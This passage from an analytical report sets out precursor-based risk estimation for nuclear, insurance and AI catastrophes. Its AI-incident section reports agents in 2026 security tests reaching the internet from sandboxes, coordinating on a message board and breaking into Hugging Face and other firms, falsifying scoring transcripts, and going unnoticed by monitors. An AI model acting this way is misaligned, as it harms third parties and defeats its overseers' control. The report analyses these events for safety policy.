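The triangle is more plausible within a single kind of hazard, since small and large gas leaks, for example, may both come from corroded pipes. Analysts can check a count with an event tree, keeping only the events they can place on a path to the disaster. For this reason, the NRC has since 1988 excluded routine reactor shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked. If most of the events in a count fail this test, the total is weak evidence about the risk of disaster.

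### When near misses look like successes

A near miss shows that a dangerous event can happen and that, on this occasion, it did not become a disaster. In the invented example, the first fact raised the estimated risk by 25 percent and the second lowered it by less than 1 percent, but people often give the second far more weight.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and people who worked in the space industry to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but participants rated a manager whose mission escaped disaster by luck almost as highly as one whose mission simply succeeded, and much more highly than one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who learned of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who did not.

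NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, described how officials claimed a safety factor of three because one seal had eroded only a third of the way through. But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong. Pieces of insulating foam also struck the shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch, and all seven astronauts aboard died.

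Some reassurance is reasonable for people who began with a high estimate of the risk. Someone who thought that half of all precursors become disasters should lower that estimate after eight that did not, because it implies only a 1 in 256 chance of that result. For someone who started at 1 in 1,000, the same eight precursors are almost no evidence that the risk is lower. An organization is probably showing the bias when it cites a failed safeguard as proof of its safety margin, or accepts a little more damage after every event that ends without disaster.

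### How the estimates compare with later accidents

For the 1970s, the precursor estimates fit the record surprisingly well. Excluding Three Mile Island, the probabilities of the significant precursors that the NRC lists for 1973 to 1979 add up to 0.96, so about one core damage accident was to be expected. Three Mile Island was the only one that happened.

This is weak support for the method. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco contribute almost three-quarters of the total, so the fit depends on the judgements made about those two events. The analysts also worked after the accident and took many of their failure rates from the same period. And if the true expected number of accidents had been only 0.2, the chance of at least one would still have been 18 percent.

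The period since then is a better test. No commercial reactor in the United States has suffered core damage since 1979. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 reactors, and taking that as a rough average for 1980 to 2025 gives about 4,400 reactor-years. The table compares this record with four estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Core damage per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 4,400 reactor-years | Chance of none |
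|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors of 1969–79 (Sattison) | 1 in 430 | 10 | 0.004% |
| Precursors of 1980–81 (Sattison) | 1 in 6,250 | 0.7 | 49% |
| Plants' own models (Travers) | 1 in 16,000 | 0.3 | 76% |
| Precursor index for 1992–97 (Travers) | 1 in 77,000 | 0.06 | 94% |

The record rules out the first estimate as a forecast for later decades. The estimate may still have been accurate when analysts made it, because regulators ordered many changes after Three Mile Island. Precursor estimates go out of date partly because operators fix the faults that precursors reveal.

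The record cannot show which of the other three estimates is best, even though the highest is 12 times the lowest. Forty-six years without an accident can show that an estimate is much too high, but not that one is too low.

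## Using AI incidents as precursor events

In the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had attacked real organizations, or tried to, during security tests. Analysts can apply the nuclear regulators' method to these incidents by choosing a path to catastrophe, listing its stages, deciding which stages each event completed, and identifying what stopped it. The incidents show that the early stages happen, but not how likely they are to escalate.

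### One path and its stages

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. One path from an agent to a catastrophe has five stages:

1. The agent acts outside the task that people gave it.
2. It reaches the internet or other systems beyond its intended environment.
3. It gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems.
4. It keeps that access long enough to prepare something larger, because nobody notices or nobody can stop it.
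5. It causes catastrophic harm, for example by shutting down a power grid.

This division is only an illustration. The NRC's analysts can draw an event tree from a reactor's design, but no accepted event tree exists for AI agents. Another analyst might add a stage in which the agent copies itself to other computers.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

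The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

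Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 or later. OpenAI set the scope and could redact anything that was not already public. METR did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response, so the public account of those events comes only from OpenAI.

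OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that six runs were involved, four of which affected the same organization. The earliest case was in April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models mistook the real systems for part of a simulation.

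The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so they did not escape from a sandbox. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

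This list is probably incomplete. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization found cases that month.

| Incident | Furthest stage reached | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Unauthorized access, kept for about two days | Many runs ended for unknown reasons, and OpenAI later stopped the tests |
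| Anthropic's three cases | Unauthorized access | Anthropic suspended its cyber tests on July 23, about three months after the earliest case |
| AISI's tests | Attempts at unauthorized access | The attempts failed, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it |

The Anthropic cases are hard to classify because the models were carrying out the hacking task they had been given, but on real systems. They arguably completed the third stage without completing the first. A good event tree would put mistaken attacks and knowing violations on separate branches, because an agent that attacks a company by mistake may stop when it learns the target is real, while one that knowingly exceeds its task may not.

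### What stopped the attack on Hugging Face

No single safeguard clearly stopped the attack. METR found that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on July 12, but does not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 19, OpenAI received its own alert about suspicious activity in its research systems, and it connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day.

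OpenAI had missed earlier chances. According to its technical report, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected software service offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7, but agents found another way out the next day.

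The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. A warning also failed to reach the people who needed it after the Davis-Besse event.

OpenAI also ran these tests without its production safety filters, its automated review of agents' actions or its monitoring of their reasoning, and a single choice of test settings removed all three. The software service was another shared weakness, since the agents used it both to communicate and to reach the internet. As in the nuclear cases, treating these safeguards as independent would understate the risk.

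### Why the incidents give no escalation probability

These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can break into a real company without human direction. But none of the agents went on to cause a disaster, and nobody has observed how often an agent with unauthorized access does.

Even the rates for the early stages differ by a factor of almost 2,000. Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 12 of AISI's runs, while unauthorized access occurred in about 1 in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. But these rates measure different things. AISI counted failed attempts, gave its agents internet access and ran a difficult hacking test with filters off. It also found that one model took most of the unsanctioned actions. For OpenAI's tests, METR reports only that the company launched "tens of thousands" of agents.

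How analysts group the events also matters. In the invented example, a rule that removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at a yearly probability of catastrophe of 0.5 percent. Suppose the government counts one event at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at AISI, and treats these five as a typical year. Under the precursor formula, the rule then at least breaks even only if the escalation probability is 1 in 1,000 or higher.

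Counting each agent or run separately instead gives about 716 precursors (700 + 6 + 10) and lowers the required escalation probability to about 1 in 143,000. The threshold for the rule stays the same, but "escalation" now means the chance that a single agent's run becomes a catastrophe, rather than the chance that a whole incident does. An analyst who combined the count from one version with the probability from the other would be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

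The absence of a catastrophe so far does little to narrow the probability that a precursor escalates into one. Five precursors with no catastrophe rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only probabilities above 45 percent. Counting 716 precursors instead of five would lower that limit to about 0.4 percent, but only if the agents acted independently, and about 700 of them were sharing information on one message board.

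Test conditions also differ from ordinary use. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when running with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But the number of events also depends on the number of runs. If ordinary use involved 10,000 times as many runs (another invented figure), a rate 100 times lower would still produce 100 times as many events. Most customers never ask an agent to hack anything, which should lower the rate further. Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation properly, because the companies mostly do not publish how many runs they conduct or how often customers use agents in comparable ways.

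### Warnings or successful containment

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes it as a major warning and possibly the last. The main argument for this view is that people noticed so late. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found its April case only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*, two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions.

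OpenAI also found that unauthorized messages between agents and attempts to probe its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. If training rewards such behavior, it could return in later models.

The same events also support a more reassuring view. The known damage was limited, and the developers had deliberately weakened their safeguards to measure what the models could do. Once people understood what was happening, they stopped the tests, informed the victims and published their findings. OpenAI attributes the events to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. Some agents refused to join the attack. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

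The warning view fits the OpenAI and Anthropic cases better, because the companies' safeguards did not stop the agents before they broke into real systems. AISI's case is more mixed, because the institute acted quickly once it discovered the activity, but by then it had lasted several days. These cases do not establish how dangerous the models are in ordinary use, where more safeguards apply.

Experiments could help decide between the two views. A developer could repeat the tests in a secure copy of the environment, first with all production safeguards on and then with one switched off at a time. It could then publish how many runs reached each stage. If nearly every run stopped at the first or second stage even with one safeguard missing, that would be good evidence of containment. If removing a single safeguard let many runs through, the incidents would look much more like warnings. The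 results would also provide some of the probabilities needed for an event tree.

OpenAI has done part of this. It concluded that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar incident. Alerts also only help if someone acts on them, and in June the staff who received an alert let the test continue.

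According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. Developers could publish how long each event went undiscovered, what ended it and how many comparable runs ended normally. If containment is working, newer models should reach the later stages less often per run and people should discover events sooner, even if better monitoring raises the total number of recorded events.

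### What the databases count

Public databases contain many more AI incidents, but most have little to do with this path. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation safety databases, held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in March 2025. Typical entries include Tesla crashes and deepfake scams. Reducing these would be worthwhile, but a government that used the total to estimate the risk from AI agents would repeat BP's mistake of relying on minor injury counts.

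The database depends on news reports that people submit and editors review, and a handful of contributors have submitted hundreds of reports each. The editors have also tried to collect responses from developers and the organizations that use their systems, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8 percent of new incidents since that effort began. Without a response, an analyst often cannot tell which safeguard failed.

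Another database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, collects news reports automatically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that it uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. But Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) left the monitor out of *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* partly because, they say, its definition is broader than those of the databases they used. Anyone using the monitor's counts should first check which events it includes.

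| Source | What it counts | Where reports come from | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | News reports that people submit | Events that journalists or contributors notice |
| OECD monitor | Harmful events, under the OECD definition | Automatic collection of news | Events that journalists notice, without the same manual review |
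| Developers' disclosures | Events that the company chooses to publish, sometimes including near misses | The company's own records | Events that the company looks for and is willing to reveal |

Databases built on news reports miss events inside a laboratory until someone makes them public. They also tend to miss harm that builds up gradually. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI and warn that such data probably misrepresent how often each kind of harm occurs.

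When a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, the researchers classified the incident by its worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. This is a reasonable way to classify kinds of harm, but it does not measure the probability that an incident would escalate to that outcome.

Developers' disclosures contain far more useful detail, including what the agents did and which safeguards were off. But a company that searches its records carefully will look worse than one that never searches. Outside investigators face a related pressure. METR says it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting independent researchers in future, and that it took this into account when writing and editing the report, although it stands by its conclusions.

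### Definitions that include near misses

Whether an event is an incident or a near miss depends on the outcome in question. The attack on Hugging Face harmed that company, but it counts only as a precursor when the outcome in question is a catastrophe. To call it a near miss, an analyst would have to show that it came close to causing a catastrophe, for example because only one more safeguard had to fail.

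Laws mostly focus on actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not include near misses. California's SB 53 covers some near misses, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behavior.

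The attack on Hugging Face shows how uncertain that definition is. No deaths or injuries were reported, so the deception clause is the part most likely to apply. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this materially increased catastrophic risk.

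Researchers have proposed broader definitions of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that treats near misses as incidents and sets out what a mandatory report should contain. Ortega's 2025 proposal would have developers write a "national security case" for each model before release, which is a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident.

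Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot help an amateur find and exploit software weaknesses. If an amateur then did so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if the attack failed. This ties the definition to particular safeguards and claims, much as an event tree does. But what must be reported also depends on how the developer writes the case, since a vague claim is harder to weaken than a precise one. Ortega illustrates the proposal with a hypothetical phishing attack, so it is unclear how many reports it would produce or whether different developers would report the same events.

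Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. They propose monitoring guidelines and a standard report form as starting points for common standards. They also cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A system that relied only on automatic alerts could therefore miss many events.

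These proposals pay less attention to what happens before a model's release. Ortega focuses on publicly released systems, although he notes that developers could also write cases for internal use. Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring only for systems already in use. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove the attack on Hugging Face, so a useful definition of a near miss should include internal tests and training.

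### Continual risk estimation

Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would estimate an AI system's risk continually while it runs. They define risk as expected harm, which is p × L from the invented example, summed over many possible outcomes.

CENTRY does not observe those probabilities or harms directly. It predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings, then measures how surprising the actual interaction is by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it had given that interaction. An action it had given a 1-in-1,000 chance therefore scores much higher than one it had given a 1-in-2 chance. It then estimates whether the problem probably came from the data, the hardware or the model, updates a risk rating for each, and can restrict the system's use of a risky component.

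How surprising an action is does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. If agents leave unauthorized messages for weeks, a monitor that learns from their behavior could come to treat them as normal. CENTRY is designed to avoid this by tracking slow changes in risk separately from fast changes in behavior, but that works only if it can tell the two apart.

Banerjee and Raju support the design with mathematical proofs and an illustrative example, and they do not list a trial on a deployed system among the paper's main contributions. The proofs rely on strong assumptions. For instance, the ratings approach the true risks only if the system's behavior reveals enough about its hidden state. They advise testing for exact agreement rather than assuming it.

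One of their results shows what such a test would require. The probability that the true risk exceeds its limit is at most η + α, where α is the probability that the rating is above its own limit and η is the probability that the rating looks acceptable while the true risk is too high. If η is 1 percent and α is 2 percent, the true risk exceeds its limit at most 3 percent of the time. Developers can estimate η for common faults, such as wrong answers, by comparing ratings with outcomes, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

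## Estimating risks that have no precursors

When not even the first stage of a disaster has happened, analysts have no precursors to count. They can instead describe the disaster in detail and ask specialists how much damage it would do and how likely it is, or ask experts and forecasters directly for a probability. Both methods produce a number even when the people answering know very little.

### Insurers and hypothetical terrorist attacks

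American insurers already estimate the cost of attacks that have never happened. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after September 11, 2001, certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism coverage, and the federal government pays part of very large losses. Insurers usually predict losses from past claims, but there have been too few large terrorist attacks for that. So each year the Treasury sends them a set of forms, known as a "data call", that includes a fictional attack, and most larger insurers must calculate what it would cost them.

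The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in detail. Terrorists seize a cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up about 70 meters above a cluster of data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. The form gives the coordinates, the size of the explosion and the share of property destroyed at each distance. Insurers must assume that 40 percent of the insured workers in the zone die. At the same moment, a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider, whose services return in four stages over a week. Each insurer chooses the provider whose failure would cost it the most.

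The insurers' answers, published in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), add up to about $14.6 billion, almost nine-tenths of it from the cyberattack. The total for the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, was about $1.5 billion. These totals leave out small insurers, liability claims and uninsured losses, so the loss to society would be larger.

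Insurers use the form to report what they would lose if the attack happened, but not how likely the attack is. The data call is therefore a precedent for estimating the loss, L, but not the probability, p.

### The proposal to do the same for AI

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar yearly exercise for AI catastrophes. Military planners and think tanks already run war games about AI, but they do not regularly produce a professional estimate of the damage. Insurers have the actuaries and software to make one, and the government can compel them to take part. By one estimate, more than 700 insurers answered the 2017 data call, compared with 57 firms in a similar exercise at the Lloyd's insurance market in 2023. The whole terrorism program costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

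The main difficulty is scale, because an AI catastrophe could be global and one failure could set off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that the damage would often be of a familiar kind, since a cyberattack destroys much the same things whether or not an AI model planned it. That is convincing for an attack on cloud services, but less so for the $10 trillion catastrophe in the invented example. That loss is 16 times the largest one the U.S. Treasury cites from a commercial model, which is $625 billion for a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack.

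Insurers may also be unwilling to price AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that data on the frequency and size of losses is missing. A data call could supply estimates of size, but those estimates would not commit anyone to paying a claim. Insurers with money at stake can still get the price wrong. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics of relying on insurers to control risk have found cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, still thinks that a specialized insurer covering a few large developers could make those developers more careful.

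### Adding probabilities to the scenarios

*Dark Speculation*, which Carpenter wrote with three co-authors, goes further than the data call by asking underwriters for a probability as well as a loss. It divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

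In each round, an agency writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe. Underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The agency adds the result to its estimates for observed events and earlier scenarios, then publishes the new total.

The mathematics comes from insurance. In a compound Poisson model, events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size:

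X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of events by then, and each Z is the loss from one event. If events arrive at a rate of λ (lambda) per year and the average loss is ξ (xi), the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. For a rare event this is the same as p × L. If there are several kinds of catastrophe, the agency adds the products for each kind, as in this invented example.

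| Scenario | Yearly rate (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long failure of cloud services | 5% | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Attack on several power grids | 1% | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| The $10 trillion catastrophe | 0.2% | $10 trillion | $20 billion |
| Total | | | $30 billion |

The paper then compares this total with the estimate of an analyst who writes no scenarios but still notices a fraction π of each imagined risk. The analyst's estimate is too low by the sum of (1 − π) × λ × ξ over all the scenarios. If π is a fifth, the estimate is $6 billion, which is $24 billion too low.

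This result is weaker than it sounds because it measures the shortfall against the underwriters' total, not the true risk. Leaving out part of a sum of positive numbers always gives a smaller sum. Suppose the true rate of the $10 trillion catastrophe is 0.02 percent, a tenth of the underwriters' estimate. The true total is then $12 billion, so the analyst who wrote no scenarios is wrong by $6 billion and the agency is wrong by $18 billion.

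The paper assumes that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, so they make the total less precise without pushing it up or down. This assumption would fail if the underwriters had all read the same alarming story, or if they all found it absurd, because their errors would then tend in the same direction.

### Why the writers and the underwriters are separate

People whose job is to imagine disasters may come to think them likely. *Dark Speculation* therefore has a separate group, the underwriters, estimate the probabilities. They can read a frightening story and decide that it will almost never happen. In the model, this improves the estimate if the underwriters lower their estimated rate sharply enough as the stories become more exaggerated.

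The paper also considers the case where underwriters are as anxious as the writers. One exaggerated scenario can then raise the total enough for a regulator to ban or delay AI, and an analyst who ignored the scenario might do better. So the case for separation depends on underwriters being skeptical of the right scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears about AI. The terrorism data call cannot confirm this, because insurers estimate only the loss for it.

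Adding detail to a scenario makes its loss easier to calculate, but it also makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as described. The chance of a cargo jet exploding over those coordinates in Ashburn at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. An estimate of p therefore has to cover the whole class of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide where that class ends. If two scenarios overlap, adding their rates counts the disasters they share twice.

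Detail also makes stories more believable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the forecasters' typical estimate for it was more than three times as high. Underwriters reading a vivid scenario could make the same mistake.

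The model's other assumptions are also doubtful, as the paper acknowledges. Attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness, and a failed power grid can bring down other systems. An AI system working against its overseers might favor actions they had not imagined. The total always leaves out events nobody imagined, so an agency that has written a hundred scenarios could become overconfident.

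Scenarios can be useful even when the probability estimates are poor. In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to produce a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway. Each step suggests a way to intervene, such as monitoring AI models for requests for help making nerve agents or checking laboratories for missing supplies. A government can take these measures without knowing p, though criminals can also learn from published scenarios.

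### What experts and forecasters estimate

The alternative is to ask researchers for the probability directly. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Different groups answered three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

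| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The researchers' expertise in building AI does not make them experts at forecasting disasters, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

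*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports lower figures. The institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions. It asked them about two outcomes by 2100, including a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
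|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |

The participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading others, but the two groups still disagreed widely. The tournament took place in 2022 and the survey of researchers in 2023, so neither reflects anything learned from the AI incidents of 2026.

### How the question changes the answer

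The survey by Grace and colleagues contains an inconsistency much like the one about Poland. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the risk from loss of control cannot be higher than the risk from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Different groups answered the two questions and people tend to give round numbers, which may explain part of the gap, but naming a specific danger probably also raises estimates by bringing that danger to mind.

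In the same survey, researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to question format. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100. Those who saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in odds gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. People with no firm belief about a rare event seem to take their answer from the scale they are given, so a survey should use more than one format and report how much the answers differ.

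### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters have underestimated near-term progress in AI. The tournament asked whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI progress, the institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

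This is a reason to distrust low risk estimates that assume AI will progress slowly. It does not directly test anyone's estimate of catastrophe, because AI can improve faster than expected without killing anyone. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

### The case against using these numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They looked for three things that could support such a probability and found none.

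An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from a reference class, a large set of similar drivers and journeys. Human extinction by AI has no such class. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from a tested theory of how objects move, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement. People can trust a forecaster's judgement when events the forecaster called 10 percent likely happened about 10 percent of the time, but nobody has such a calibration record for events this rare.

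A track record in forecasting such rare events would be hard to build. Forecasting competitions often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the true yearly risk is 0.05 percent and a forecaster says 0.5 percent. This tenfold error adds an average of only 0.00002 to the forecaster's score, far too little to notice among ordinary questions. Exposing it would take about 600 independent questions of the same kind, by the rule of three.

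Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that legitimacy requires a government to give people reasons for restricting what they may do, and that a guess reasonable people can reject is a poor reason. They prefer policies whose value does not depend on the risk estimate.

These are strong objections to treating a single figure such as 5 percent as a measurement. But a government cannot avoid estimating the risk by refusing to name a number. If it accepts the invented values of C, L and r but rejects the rule as not worth the money, it is acting as though p were below the break-even threshold of 0.5 percent. No reference class, theory or calibration record supports that implied estimate either. The forecasters' figures remain unreliable, but that is no reason to assume that the risk is negligible.

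### Comparing a range with the threshold

Even a wide range for p can sometimes show whether p is above or below the threshold. The table uses three invented ranges for the yearly risk in the running example.

| Range for p | Expected yearly benefit if r = 10% | Result at a cost of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% to 3% | $6–30 billion | The rule passes |
| 0.01% to 0.3% | $0.1–3 billion | The rule fails |
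| 0.05% to 2% | $0.5–20 billion | The range does not settle it |

In the first case, people who disagree by a factor of five can still agree on the rule, because the whole range is above 0.5 percent. In the third, the decision depends on how much weight each end of the range deserves. If p must be either 0.05 or 2 percent, the rule breaks even when the higher figure has a 23 percent chance of being right. Taking the middle of the range can mislead, because the result depends on how the middle is calculated. The rule passes at the ordinary average of the two figures, about 1 percent, but fails at their geometric mean, 0.32 percent, which many forecasters prefer for combining estimates. Expected loss depends on the ordinary average, so a few people with high estimates can decide the result, and it matters a great deal who they are and why they hold those estimates.

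The same test applies to the tournament's estimates once they are converted to yearly risks. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, a 2.1 percent risk that AI kills a tenth of humanity is about 0.03 percent a year, and a 12 percent risk is about 0.16 percent. Both are below 0.5 percent, but that threshold is for a loss of $10 trillion. If a tenth of Americans died, the loss would be $340 trillion at $10 million per life. With the cost still at the invented $5 billion and r at 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 0.015 percent, and both groups' estimates exceed it.

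Some people in each group gave answers much lower than the median, and a range wide enough to include everyone would rarely give a clear result. The result also depends on r. If the rule removes only 1 percent of the risk, the threshold rises to about 0.15 percent, so the rule fails on the superforecasters' estimate and barely passes on the experts'.

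## Judging whether a rule lowers the risk

A high probability of catastrophe is a reason to look for a rule that lowers it, but it doesn't show that a particular rule would. A government could correctly estimate that p is far above the break-even threshold and still adopt a rule that doesn't reduce the risk at all (r = 0). Estimating r therefore requires separate evidence, mostly about how a legal requirement would prevent an accident.

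### From a requirement to a lower risk

Suppose the invented rule requires frontier developers to monitor their AI agents and stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. To prevent a catastrophe, the rule must cover the developers who create the risk, and they must comply. Compliance must then make dangerous events rarer, and some of the prevented events must be ones that could have become disasters. An analyst can estimate each step separately and multiply the results.

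| Step | What the analyst estimates | Where the evidence comes from | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required action | Share of the risk that comes from developers the rule covers | The law's text, incident records, scenarios | 80% |
| Compliance | Share of that risk for which developers do what the rule requires | Audits, inspections, system logs | 80% |
| Change in hazard | Fall in precursor events where developers comply | Tests with and without the safeguard, precursor counts | 50% |
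| Change in disaster probability | How much of that fall carries over to catastrophes | Event trees, severity of the prevented events | 50% |

r = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16

With the invented cost of $5 billion and loss of $10 trillion, a rule that removes 16 percent of the risk breaks even when p is about 0.31 percent. But small errors compound, so if all four true values are a fifth lower than the analyst thinks, r is only 6.6 percent and the threshold rises to 0.76 percent.

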